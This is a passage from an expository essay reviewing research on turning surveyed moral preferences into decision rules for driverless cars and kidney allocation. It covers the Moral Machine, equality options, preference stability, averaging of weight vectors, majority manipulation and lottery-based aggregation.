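Awad and colleagues studied 492,921 visitors who gave their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and found no characteristic that divided people into groups with opposite preferences. Men and women, for example, both spared female characters more often, although women had a stronger preference for doing so. The world average therefore doesn't hide opposite preferences between such groups, but people within each group may still disagree sharply.

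Countries differed more, and the 130 with at least 100 respondents each fell into three clusters. In a mostly Asian and Middle Eastern cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, the preference for sparing the young was much weaker. In a cluster made up of Latin America, France and some places with French ties, it was much stronger, as were the preferences for sparing women and fit people. A car programmed with the world average would favour the young too much for the first cluster and too little for the second.

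### Adding an option to treat people equally

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that the Moral Machine had found preferences for unequal treatment because it offered no other option. They recruited samples that roughly matched the populations of the United States and the United Kingdom. After excluding 647 people who failed attention checks, they randomly divided the remaining 2,352 participants into two groups.

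The first group, of 1,129 people, answered a simplified version of the Moral Machine. They said, for instance, whether the car should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The second group, of 1,223 people, were also given the option to treat the lives of both equally. Each question dealt with one attribute and asked how people wanted cars to act in general.

When people had to choose, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when that was an option. About 80% wanted children and elderly people to be treated equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more lives or fewer.

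In a second study, Bigman and Gray reworded the third option, in case people had picked it only because it did not mention killing. The new wording had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Of 843 Americans, 92.6% wanted the car to ignore gender, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% status. Legality was the exception, as 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who obey the law over people who break it.

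In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people it would kill and whether it would have to swerve. The other's also depended on people's age, gender and status. Most participants (89.9%) chose the first car.

The Moral Machine team replied to Bigman and Gray in the same issue of *Nature*. They accepted that how researchers ask can affect what they find, but objected that the new option, "treat equally", sounds pleasant, while the other two options both involve killing somebody. Fewer people would choose the same policy if it were described as a car that kills children and elderly people indiscriminately. They pointed out that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions with the second study's more neutral wording. Part of that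 fall may be due to the second study's use of an online convenience sample instead of a representative one. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness and status.

The team also published its own evidence, from a page that some visitors had seen after the 13 dilemmas. The page had nine sliders, one for each attribute, which visitors could use to set how much that attribute should matter. The middle of the age slider meant that a baby and an elderly person should count the same. 585,531 people moved at least one slider, and the table compares their answers with the other results.

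| Attribute | Moral Machine dilemmas | Moral Machine sliders | Bigman and Gray, with an equality option |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lives | second-largest effect | strong preference | saving more was the most common answer |
| Youth | 0.49, third largest | strong preference | about 80% for equality |
| Crossing legally | fourth largest | strong preference | 53.1% favour the law-abiding in the second study |
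| Higher status | fifth largest | equality most common | 84.7% would ignore it |
| Fitness | sixth largest | equality most common | 88.8% would ignore it |
| Women | seventh largest | equality most common | 92.6% to 97.9% for equality |

Under both methods, most people appear not to want a car to distinguish between people by status, fitness or gender. The result for status is the most striking, because the dilemmas had produced a clear preference for sparing executives over homeless people. The Moral Machine team suggest that this preference reflects an implicit bias, and that visitors would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it.

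It remains unresolved whether people want a driverless car to favour the young. The slider users had volunteered for the site and had just made 13 forced choices, and each slider started at a rough estimate of their preference based on those choices. These conditions might have made them more likely to favour the young. The words "treat equally" might have made Bigman and Gray's participants more likely to choose equality. A designer could cite either result to support a rule on age.

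### How a forced choice strengthens a weak preference

The Moral Machine team argued that people who wanted the car to ignore age could have shown this through their choices. The two groups in an age dilemma have the same number of people and the same mix of sexes, so a participant could have decided by another difference, such as who was crossing legally. If millions had done this, the effect of age would have disappeared.

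The survey will show no preference about age only if nearly all visitors ignore age. Suppose that 80% ignore it completely and 20% always spare the young. The 80% divide evenly, so the young are spared 60% of the time and sacrificed 40%, an effect of 0.20. With tens of millions of answers, this would clearly not be due to chance. Ignoring age works as an abstention, so it cannot defeat a minority that always votes the same way. To cancel out that minority, another 20% of visitors would have to sacrifice the young every time, which believers in equality don't want either.

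People who favour equality do not always divide evenly when a question forces them to choose. In Bigman and Gray's first study, only 2.1% of those who could choose equality wanted the car to distinguish between men and women. People were assigned to groups at random, so the proportion should have been about the same in the group that had to choose. Yet 87.7% of that group saved women. At least 85 of those percentage points must have come from people who would have chosen equality if they could. They had a slight leaning, perhaps from custom, and used it to make a choice they did not think the car should make.

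Building the result into a machine exaggerates it again. A person who leans slightly towards one side will still choose the other some of the time, but a car that follows the majority would turn even the 53 to 47 preference for staying on course into a rule without exceptions.

Nearly 98% of those who had the choice preferred something other than a rule that saved women over men, so the preference against such a rule would be close to unanimous. The unanimity condition would still not rule it out, because the condition compares only the options that people have ranked, and the forced choice leaves out the option almost everyone likes best. The pooling could be fair, so a designer who checked it would find nothing wrong.

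Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the dilemmas forced people to choose between Black and white characters. The pooled answers might well reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars that discriminate by race.

These results don't prove, though, that people reject as a policy what they accept in a single case. Both groups in the first study answered questions about how to program cars, and the forced answers still closely matched the Moral Machine's. The missing option seems to have made more difference than the move from a case to a policy. The two groups were also made up of different people. The sliders come closer to a proper test, because the same visitors judged individual crashes and then said how much each attribute should matter in general. The only clear reversal in their answers was on status.

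Equal treatment is also an incomplete instruction. If a car must hit either one man or one woman, ignoring gender does not determine which. The car needs a fallback, which could be staying in its lane or choosing at random. In Bigman and Gray's third study, most people accepted a car with such a fallback.

### Approving of a car and refusing to buy it

In all of these studies, people judged crashes involving strangers. Awad and colleagues did not ask visitors to imagine themselves or their relatives in the car, partly because their earlier work had found that this made little difference to what people considered moral. That work also found that it strongly affected what people would buy.

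*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, by three researchers who later helped to plan the Moral Machine, describes six online surveys of Americans from 2015. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The same people rated the most moral way to program cars on a scale from 0 (protecting the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimising deaths), and the median answer was 85. Approval of the sacrifice depended on how many people it would save. In the second survey, average approval was 23% when it would save only one pedestrian.

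In the third survey, people were much less willing to buy a car that would sacrifice them than one that would protect them. Yet those who imagined a family member in the car with them still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the morality scale (95% confidence interval 54 to 66).

In the fourth survey, 267 people each divided 100 points among several crash algorithms, first by how moral the algorithms were, then by how comfortable they would be with other cars using them, and finally by how likely they would be to buy a car that used them. An algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for use in their own.

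This is a social dilemma, in which everyone gains if others follow a rule but each person is tempted to break it. Governments often deal with such problems by making the rule compulsory, as with vaccination before school, so the researchers also asked about legal enforcement. In the fifth survey, 376 people gave passenger sacrifice a median of 70 for morality, but their average support for enforcing it by law was below the midpoint in every scenario. Support was greatest for cars that would save ten lives, with a confidence interval of 33 to 46.

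In the sixth survey, 393 people rated how likely they would be to buy a driverless car. The median was 59 if the government did not regulate how the car handled such sacrifices, and 21 if it did. The researchers expected driverless cars to prevent many ordinary accidents, so they warn that regulation could put people off buying them and lead to more deaths than the sacrifices would prevent.

These surveys are the main evidence that people can endorse a rule for others but reject it when it puts them at risk. They show this better than the equality studies do, because the same people gave both kinds of answer. If a designer pooled only their moral judgments, the car would sacrifice its passengers, and many of the people surveyed would refuse to ride in it.

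The refusal to buy the car could be plain self-interest, which a designer might feel entitled to overrule. It could also be a moral judgement, since a mother can consistently believe that fewer deaths are better and that she owes her own child special protection. A question about the most moral way to program cars in general would not capture that judgement. The low support for regulation fits either explanation.

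The researchers also asked respondents to imagine themselves only as passengers. Most people are pedestrians as well, and a car that always protects its passengers will sometimes run over pedestrians. Nobody asked respondents to compare a world in which every car sacrifices its passengers with one in which every car protects them, without knowing whether they would be passengers or pedestrians. They might have preferred the first. The researchers cautioned that they had measured opinion at the start of a public debate, and that it might change.

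### Whether people give the same answer twice

A pooled rule usually rests on one answer per person to each question. It still represents those people a year later only if their views haven't changed. Some of the best evidence on whether such views last concerns who should receive a donated kidney, which is also a choice between lives.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between two fictional patients at a time, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, including six that appeared in every session with their layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. In the larger of two studies, which included 52 people after exclusions, these six pairs appeared twice per session.

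People gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time when one patient had a much stronger claim, but between 85.8% and 87.9% of the time on the three controversial pairs. Only five of the 52 participants gave consistent answers on all six pairs.

Carelessness does not seem to explain why people changed their answers. On the controversial pairs, they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For one pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. People also changed their answers more often when their other choices suggested that they valued the two patients almost equally. Some may have been indifferent, in which case switching between the patients does not mean that they changed their minds.

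In one of these pairs, patient A would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. Participants chose A 52.9% of the time, but gave their own usual answer only 86.4% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues conclude that one cannot be certain which patient the group prefers. By a rough calculation that treats each person's changes of answer as independent, B would come out ahead in a single survey of these 52 people about one time in five.

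A larger survey would largely solve that problem because independent changes would almost cancel out, much as Conitzer and colleagues hoped. But the total would still describe a nearly evenly divided group, many of them unsure. A larger survey also would not help if the tool were meant to reflect one doctor's values, or if an event such as a widely reported crash moved everyone in the same direction.

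The researchers also trained software to imitate each participant, making a separate version from each session. Two versions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs, compared with 73.4% for versions of two different people, so by this measure people were only slightly more consistent with themselves than with strangers. Some of the disagreement comes from imperfect software, since even versions of an invented participant who followed fixed rules agreed only 88.6% of the time.

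A larger study the next year, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found much the same. It followed 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated kidney dilemma 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the dilemma. Over time, software trained on people's earlier answers also became worse at predicting the choices of those whose answers were unstable.

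The researchers found that some people came to rely on fewer features of the patients, while others' answers seemed to vary at random. A designer should probably ignore changes caused by tiredness and respect those that come from reflection, but a record of clicks does not distinguish between them well. If a contributor has thought again and now rejects her earlier answer, a rule built on that answer no longer has her support, even if the software applies it correctly.

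### What people mean by a choice

Interviews can recover some of what survey clicks leave out. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues asked 20 Americans to imagine they were on a hospital committee writing rules for kidney allocation (*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, 2025). The participants said which features of a patient should count, chose one patient from each of three pairs and explained their reasoning. Two of the pairs were the same for everyone, and the group split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

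People who cared about the same feature often had different reasons. Several wanted to give weight to time on the waiting list, some because a long wait meant an urgent need, others because it meant years of suffering on dialysis, and others because it was fair to take people in order. These reasons can lead to different decisions about a patient who has just joined the list but has a year to live. Participants also differed over dependents, with some counting how many a patient had and others caring only whether the patient had any.

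Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions during the interview. One had said that a patient's ability to work should not matter, then began to use it as a sign of how good the patient's life would be. Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their judgements. Another participant said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision" about a choice that a survey would have counted like any other.

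Almost all of the participants ruled out race, gender, religion and sexual orientation without being asked. Many survey methods would have difficulty recording such a prohibition because they describe each person by a *preference vector*, a list of weights showing how much each feature of an option counts for that person. Someone who forbids using a feature gets a weight of zero, and so does someone who does not care about it. If the designer then averages the weights, and a few other contributors have a positive one, the pooled rule will use the feature, even if the software perfectly predicted the choices of the people who forbade it.

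When the researchers asked interview participants how they had decided, many also confused this with the method they would recommend for everyone. If people confuse the two in a long conversation, a designer cannot assume that a click on a screen expresses only one of them, which makes it harder to know whether people would accept a rule as a policy.

### Testing a finished rule

None of these researchers asked their participants whether they accepted the complete rule that their pooled answers would produce. Bigman and Gray's choice between two cars came fairly close, as did the questions about buying a regulated car. But in both cases people judged a short description of a principle, without seeing the full range of crashes in which it would determine who died.

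Bigman and Gray's participants considered eight attributes one at a time, so their answers don't show whether they would like the combination. They might not, just as Asha, Ben and Carol each disliked the rule they had passed clause by clause. The Moral Machine varied its attributes together, but its published effects are averages for each attribute separately.

These results also do not show that no individual would accept a rule. Even in the most one-sided results, 2.1% of people wanted cars to distinguish between men and women, and about 10% chose the car that took account of age, gender and status.

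A designer could still run a much better test than any of these. The designer would show contributors what the finished rule does in a varied set of crashes, including some in which they or their children die, as passengers and as pedestrians. Contributors would also see alternatives, including ignoring personal features and braking in the lane. They would accept or reject each rule as a whole and mark anything they regard as a prohibition. Some weeks later the designer would ask the same people again, since in the kidney studies roughly one answer in eight to a hard question differed from the person's usual one.

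## Decision rules built from pooled answers

A finished rule has to cover every crash, including those that no survey described. Noothigattu and colleagues built a prototype of such a rule from the Moral Machine answers. Given a few possible outcomes, it picks the one that contributors would find least bad, according to a model of their preferences. The team meant it only for emergencies in which no technical means can prevent the crash and the law does not settle what to do.

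### From clicks to a choice

The prototype works in four steps.

1. *Collecting answers.* The team used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 visitors, about 14 each.
2. *Learning each person's preferences.* A list of 23 numbers describes who would die in an outcome: whether they are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are of each of the 20 characters, and how many there are in total. For each visitor, software finds a preference vector with one weight per number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives that person's score for the outcome.
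3. *Averaging.* The software averages the 1.3 million vectors into one. A car has a split second to act and could not consult 1.3 million separate models, so this happens in advance.
4. *Choosing.* In an emergency, the car scores the available outcomes with the average vector and takes the one with the highest score.

People are not perfectly consistent, so the learning step treats each answer as partly random. If β is a person's vector, and *x* and *z* describe two outcomes, the person chooses *x* with probability

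$$P(x\text{ over }z)=\Phi\big(\beta\cdot(x-z)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 84% and a lead of 2 gives 98%. The software looks for the weights that make the visitor's actual answers most probable.

Decisive people therefore get larger weights. If two visitors have the same priorities, but one applies them every time and the other wavers, the model can fit the first visitor's consistency only with a bigger gap between the options' scores. Averaging counts each visitor's vector once, but the decisive visitor's larger weights move the average more. Because each visitor gives only 14 answers, some will also look decisive by chance.

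### Why most voting rules then agree

Designers usually have to choose among voting rules that can give different winners, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this choice hardly matters in their system. The option with the highest average score wins, or at least ties, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike and never penalises an option for rising in somebody's ranking. These rules include the Borda count, a simple count of first choices and most other familiar methods.

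The proof depends on averaging, which replaces 1.3 million different people with one vector plus random noise. This is equivalent to a crowd of imaginary voters who share the average preferences and differ only by chance. Suppose staying in lane has a higher average score than swerving. Any ranking that puts staying above swerving is then at least as common in the imaginary crowd as the same ranking with the two exchanged, so no reasonable voting method can choose swerving as the sole winner.

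Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extend the result to other kinds of random noise and to weaker definitions of what makes one option better than another. They also point out how much the result depends on the model. When voters can rank options in any order, no voting rule meets the stricter of their standards for following pairwise majorities, because majority preferences can form a cycle.

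The preferences of a crowd that shares one vector contain no cycles. If the real contributors' preferences form a cycle, averaging will still produce a ranking, which depends on the sizes of people's weights. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that summarising the contributors with several vectors might be more accurate. Their theorem would then no longer apply, and they leave open how to combine the vectors.

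The single vector does make the car more consistent. Under an ordinary Borda count, removing a losing option can change the winner. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example in which half the voters rank five options X, U, V, Y, W and the other half rank them Y, W, X, U, V. X wins. If U and V become impossible, Y wins, although no voter has changed their ranking of X and Y. A car that used this method could change whom it hits because an option it would not have chosen became unavailable. The prototype gives each outcome its own fixed score, so removing a losing option cannot change its choice.

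### How the team tested it

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested the learning step on 20 simulated voters whose true preferences they knew. They described outcomes by 10 features and offered five options at a time. After 30 comparisons per voter, the learned weights gave the same winner as the true ones 84.3% of the time, and after 100 comparisons, 92.4%. With 20 features, closer to the Moral Machine's 23, the figure after 30 comparisons fell to 74.6%. Real visitors had made fewer than 15 comparisons each, which the team accepts may be too few to model individuals accurately. It cites a follow-up study that predicted Moral Machine answers better by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so that all the answers help to estimate each person's weights. Some visitors may also have answered hastily or without knowing enough, but the team expects much of that noise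 to average out.

A test of the averaging step on the real data compared the average vector's choice with the winner of a Borda count among the individual models in 3,000 dilemmas. The Borda winner was estimated from a random sample of visitors. The two choices matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten.

The 98.2% figure compares one model with another. It measures how well a single vector can stand in for a simulated electorate, but not how often the car would do what the actual 1.3 million visitors want. The test of the learning step could not be repeated on the Moral Machine data, because nobody knows what those visitors would choose, as a group, in a new dilemma.

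Later work gives some idea of how accurate the individual models are. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, fitted a similar model to 200 Moral Machine users who had answered far more dilemmas than most, then tested it on answers held out of the fitting. It predicted 60.1% of them correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Letting the model include combinations of characters lowered its accuracy to 58.1%. Some of these users may have been answering partly at random, which no model could predict.

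Errors of this size can cancel out when a designer averages a million vectors. They are a bigger problem when predicting whether a particular contributor would accept the result, because that requires an accurate model of that contributor.

### Killing the homeless person

The Outline asked Ariel Procaccia, one of the prototype's developers, whom it would kill in a series of simple dilemmas. It would run over one person to avoid running over two. It would kill a criminal rather than someone who was not a criminal, and a homeless person rather than someone who was not homeless.

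This result fits well with James Grimmelmann's criticism that such a system is only as ethical as large numbers of people are. Procaccia acknowledged the approach's limitations and said the system was a proof of concept, not ready for use. He said that whether it looked promising depended on whether one thought democracy was the right way to settle such questions, and that he was "a big believer" in democracy despite its flaws.

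That would be a good reply if the contributors had voted for a rule of killing the homeless person, but they clicked on pictures of groups, most of which differed in several ways at once. On the Moral Machine's sliders, visitors most often gave social status no weight. If the same people voted on whether cars should kill homeless people first, they might well reject the rule. Procaccia's appeal to democracy supports holding that vote at least as much as it supports the prototype.

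Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether gender and profession should play any part in deciding who lives. Deleting the weight for homelessness would be easy, but someone other than the contributors would then have edited the rule. The team favours a design that applies legal and ethical principles first, wherever people can state them, and uses the pooled vector only to settle what those principles leave open.

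### What averaging preserves

Averaging has a real advantage over the clause-by-clause votes that let Asha, Ben and Carol pass a rule they all disliked. If every person's score favours outcome *a* over outcome *b*, so does the average, because

$$\bar\beta\cdot(a-b)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i\cdot(a-b)$$

and a sum of positive numbers is positive. The averaging step therefore satisfies the unanimity condition in every single case.

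It also does so for the rule as a whole, provided that people judge a rule by adding up their scores over all the cases it covers. If every contributor gave some other rule a higher total, that rule's average total would be higher too. But the car already chooses the option with the highest average score in every case, so no rule can have a higher average total. Asha, Ben and Carol ran into trouble because their ballots recorded a mild "yes" and a strong "no" as equal and opposite, a difference that weights can record.

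Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a more general argument for adding up scores. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that if a society's preferences meet certain standards of rationality under uncertainty, and if society is indifferent whenever all its members are, then its preferences must be a weighted sum of theirs. Combining preferences in any other way means giving up one of those conditions.

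All of this assumes that a large enough gain in one case can make up for a loss in another, but many people hold moral views that do not allow such trade-offs.

### A cost or a prohibition

Suppose three contributors each give one point for every life saved. The first also subtracts 30 points if the car kills a passenger, the second if it hits a bystander who was in no danger, and the third if it hits a child. In each of three emergencies, the car can save 12 more lives than it otherwise would, but only by doing one of these things. Doing nothing scores zero.

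| Contributor's objection | Kill a passenger | Hit a bystander | Hit a child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To killing a passenger | −18 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| To hitting a bystander | 12 | −18 | 12 | 6 |
| To hitting a child | 12 | 12 | −18 | 6 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Only one of the three people objects in each emergency, so the average penalty is 10 and the average score is 12 minus 10, or 2. The car acts all three times and saves 36 lives.

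If the 30 is a harm that benefits can outweigh, this result is good for everybody. Each person dislikes one of the three acts but thinks the 36 lives outweigh it, for a total of plus 6. Each would prefer a rule without the act they object to, but all three would rather have this rule than none.

If the 30 stands for a prohibition, all three contributors reject the pooled rule. The first refuses any rule under which the car kills a passenger, however many lives it saves elsewhere, and the other two feel the same about bystanders and children. The numbers, the calculation and the car's behaviour are unchanged, but all three would now prefer a car that does none of these things. The proof that averaging respects unanimity is still correct, but it applies to the scores, which no longer represent what these people want.

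If a contributor never lets the car kill a passenger, no finite weight fits their answers best, because a larger negative weight on passenger deaths always makes their refusals more probable under the model. Designers usually limit the weight by penalizing large values or scaling every vector to the same length. The final number, here minus 30, therefore reflects that technical choice as much as the person's morality.

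Survey answers often don't show whether someone would never kill a passenger to save others or would do it to save enough people. No group in the Moral Machine had more than five characters, so somebody who would kill a passenger to save 12 people but not to save five gives the same answers as somebody who would not do it to save a million. To tell them apart, the designer would have to ask about much larger numbers, or ask whether any number would be enough.

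Setting the weight to minus infinity gives every contributor a veto over every case, and leaves the car with no permitted action when each available outcome breaks somebody's prohibition. A more workable method is to list the prohibitions separately and rule out forbidden acts before any scoring, in line with the principles-first design that Noothigattu and colleagues propose. Under this method, the car in the example would save none of the 36 lives.

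A defender of averaging could reply that losing 36 lives to respect three people's scruples is terrible, and that the three might relent if they saw the total. If they did, their prohibitions were really strong objections that could be outweighed, and the average was right to treat them that way. But the only way to find out whether they would relent is to show them the total and ask.

### How much influence a minority gets

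Unanimity doesn't help when contributors disagree, as they usually do in moral dilemmas. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) worked out how averaging treats a minority. They assumed two groups, with identical vectors within each group, and set every vector's length to 1 so that only its direction matters.

The angle between the two vectors measures how much the groups disagree. If outcomes vary equally in every direction, groups whose vectors are 90 degrees apart disagree about half of all cases, and groups 180 degrees apart disagree about everything. The average vector lies somewhere between the two. The minority's share of the disputed cases is the angle from the majority's vector to the average, φ, divided by the angle between the groups, γ. If the minority is a fraction α of the population, then

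$$\text{minority's share}=\frac{\varphi}{\gamma},\qquad \tan\varphi=\frac{\alpha\sin\gamma}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\gamma}$$

For a minority of 30%, this gives the following results.

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority always has less influence than its 30% share, and it has the least when it disagrees most. When the groups are completely opposed, the minority's vector points in the opposite direction to the majority's. Adding it shortens the average vector but does not turn it, and the car's decisions depend only on the direction.

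Averaging is still better for minorities than voting on each case, where a united majority of 70% would win every dispute. Because the vectors record how much each issue matters to each group, the minority tends to win the cases that depend mainly on its own priorities.

#### Lying to the machine

Even that concession can disappear if people answer strategically. Suppose the 70% care only about the number of lives, and the 30% only about protecting passengers. If everyone answers honestly, the average gives a weight of 0.7 to lives and 0.3 to passengers. Now suppose the majority pretend to dislike passengers, giving 0.90 to lives and −0.43 to passengers. Their answers cancel the minority's concern for passengers (0.7 × −0.43 + 0.3 × 1 is about zero), so the car ignores passengers, which is what the majority wanted.

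Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority can always do this, whatever the minority reports. In any stable situation, where neither group could do better by changing its answers, the majority wins every disputed case. No stable situation exists if the groups are almost completely opposed, which for a 30% minority means an angle of about 155 degrees or more between them. They argue informally that the majority would not have to conspire, because it is enough for each person to know how large the groups are and which way the average points.

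Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to lie, because no car was going to follow their answers. People would have more reason to lie if they knew their answers would be built into real cars.

#### Medians and lotteries

One alternative to averaging is to take the median of each weight. In the two-group case, nobody gains by lying under this rule, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Feffer and colleagues regard this as arguably worse than averaging. Another kind of median, the vector with the smallest total distance to all the reported vectors, does not always remove the incentive to lie.

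Random dictatorship picks one contributor by lot and uses that person's vector. A 30% minority has a 30% chance of supplying the vector, so its influence is proportional on average. Nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, because whatever they report may become the rule. Economists have disliked the method because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everybody who was not drawn. Many people would presumably share that dislike for a decision as serious as whom a car should kill. Feffer and colleagues do not think a better formula would be enough, and want people with conflicting values to have ways to debate the matter.

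Unlike averaging, a lottery guarantees that at least one person accepts the whole rule, including its prohibitions, provided the designer draws once and keeps the result. Drawing again for each crash would lose this guarantee. In the example of the three emergencies, the car might kill a passenger under one person's vector, hit a bystander under another's and hit a child under a third's, again breaking all three prohibitions.

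A designer can also give a minority its proportional share without a lottery. In Feffer and colleagues' two-group model, the designer could turn the majority's vector 30% of the way towards the minority's. If the groups are 90 degrees apart, this turns the vector 27 degrees, whereas averaging turns it only 23. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) reports that a fixed rule of this kind, with one weight per feature, can achieve proportional influence over a long series of decisions. The method it studies needs enough answers from each person to learn individual vectors precisely, and the Moral Machine does not have that many answers per person.

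### Breaking ties between kidney patients

A pooled rule can do less damage if designers use it for fewer decisions. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) tried this for kidney exchanges, which help patients who have a willing donor with the wrong blood or tissue type. Two pairs can swap donors if each patient's donor suits the other patient. An algorithm searches for the set of swaps that gives the most people a kidney. Often several sets are equally good, and the study used public opinion only to choose among these.

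The researchers first asked which patient features should count at all. A hundred online workers each named four that an allocation policy should consider and four that it should not. Most thought race unacceptable. Age had 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, and the researchers kept it along with drinking habits and general health. This first stage keeps features that most people reject out of the rule, a safeguard the driverless-car prototype lacks, but it does not protect the minority who objected to using age.

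The researchers then combined two ages, two levels of drinking and two states of health into eight patient types. They showed another 289 workers all 28 possible pairs and asked which patient in each pair should get the one available kidney. A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major illness won 94.0% of comparisons. A 70-year-old who had five drinks a day and whose skin cancer was in remission won 6.4%.

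Instead of learning a vector for each worker, Freedman and colleagues fitted one set of scores to everybody's answers. In their model, the probability that a random worker prefers type *i* to type *j* is

$$P(i\text{ over }j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}$$

where *p* is the score of each type. The top type scored 1, the next 0.236 and the bottom one 0.003.

These scores reflect how often people prefer one type of patient to another, not how much they value each patient's life. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if 90% of people prefer a young patient to an old one, they don't necessarily think the young patient is worth nine times as much, because they might all have only a slight preference. Freedman and colleagues make a similar point about their own figures. They would not use the scores to weigh two patients of one type against three of another, because their survey had never asked about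 that.

To check whether the sizes of the scores mattered, the researchers replaced them with almost equal ones, running from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order. The simulated exchange treated each type of patient nearly the same as before. When a pooled rule only breaks ties, its effect depends almost entirely on the order of the types.

Using the public's scores only to break ties still affects some patients a great deal. In simulations of five years of daily matching, about 62% of patients got a match with or without the scores. But the scores made the top-ranked type of patient almost twice as likely to get a match as the bottom-ranked type, whereas every type had roughly the same chance without them. Nearly all of this difference fell on pairs who were already hard to match, such as those where the patient had type O blood. A 70-year-old heavy drinker with type O blood could lose much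 of his chance of a kidney, while the rule would hardly affect one with an easily matched blood type.

None of the 289 workers had to imagine themselves as that patient. Freedman and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept and advise against using their scores in a real exchange. They think patients, donors, surgeons and policymakers should help set the weights, with expert advice on questions such as what remission means for a patient's prospects.

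### Giving votes to moral principles

Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, tried pooling people's principles instead of their weights. They took 51,122 visitors who had answered all 13 Moral Machine dilemmas and measured how often each person's choices fitted six principles. Three were versions of utilitarianism: save the most lives including animals', save the most human lives, and save the most years of human life. The other three were to sacrifice passengers instead of pedestrians, to do the same but avoid swerving when that was impossible, and to protect people crossing legally.

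The researchers then set up an imaginary parliament of 100 delegates and gave each principle seats in proportion to how well it fitted people's choices. The parliament decided each dilemma by one of three methods: a simple majority, a form of Borda count in which delegates could give an option no points if their principle didn't cover it, or a decision by the largest party alone. The researchers counted how many of the six principles each decision respected and how many it violated.

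The Borda count, which is meant to avoid outcomes that many voters find unacceptable, seemed to do best on average. But the results varied so much between dilemmas, with a standard deviation of about one principle out of six, that Kuilman and colleagues drew no conclusion from the difference. They argue that comparing the averages would be misleading because any of these voting systems will produce undesirable decisions in some unusual cases.

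The researchers are more worried about what goes into the parliament. Virtue ethics has no delegates because they could not turn it into a formula, so people who think in those terms are not represented. They also left out social status, gender and fitness, on the grounds that none of their six principles uses them. As a result, no delegate would favor killing a person for being homeless. The researchers settled that question when they chose the principles, before any votes were counted, and most contributors would probably approve.

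### Four kinds of decision compared

In August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues compared several pooling methods on four sets of real choices. These concerned who should get a kidney, which charities should receive donated food, which answers a language model should give, and the Moral Machine's dilemmas. They learned a vector of weights for each contributor and used it to measure how much better or worse off that person would be under each method than if a coin toss settled every choice.

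One study compared four rules: the average vector, which by design gives the highest total; a random dictatorship, which follows one contributor chosen by lottery; one model fitted to everyone's comparisons, which is how companies usually train language models; and the highest total that keeps everybody above some minimum. The study also showed that the lottery does not need an actual draw, because a single model that answers with the right probabilities can give each contributor the same expected result as the lottery, or come as close to it as the designer likes.

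| Decision | Accuracy in predicting a person's other choices | Share of the best total that random dictatorship loses |
|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 87.8% | 15.7% |
| Language-model answers | 74.5% | 26.0% |
| Donated food | 79.5% | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine dilemmas | 60.1% | 41.8% |

On kidneys and food, people mostly agreed on whether each feature should count for or against an option, but differed on how much. In the other two domains, they often disagreed on the direction too. The lottery lost least where the average majority was largest, because a randomly chosen person is then likely to agree with most of the others.

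In theory, the lottery can lose almost all of the value at stake. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved this with a case in which a few people care intensely about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. The person drawn will probably belong to the majority, in which case the few will suffer badly to satisfy a slight preference. The researchers did not find this pattern in any of the four datasets.

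The Moral Machine figure of 41.8% may partly reflect poor measurement rather than moral disagreement. The researchers split each person's answers at random into two halves and used each half to estimate how including one contributor would help or harm another. The two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.08 for the Moral Machine, against 0.90 for kidneys. When individual vectors are this unreliable, the lottery often draws an inaccurate one, which may account for part of the loss.

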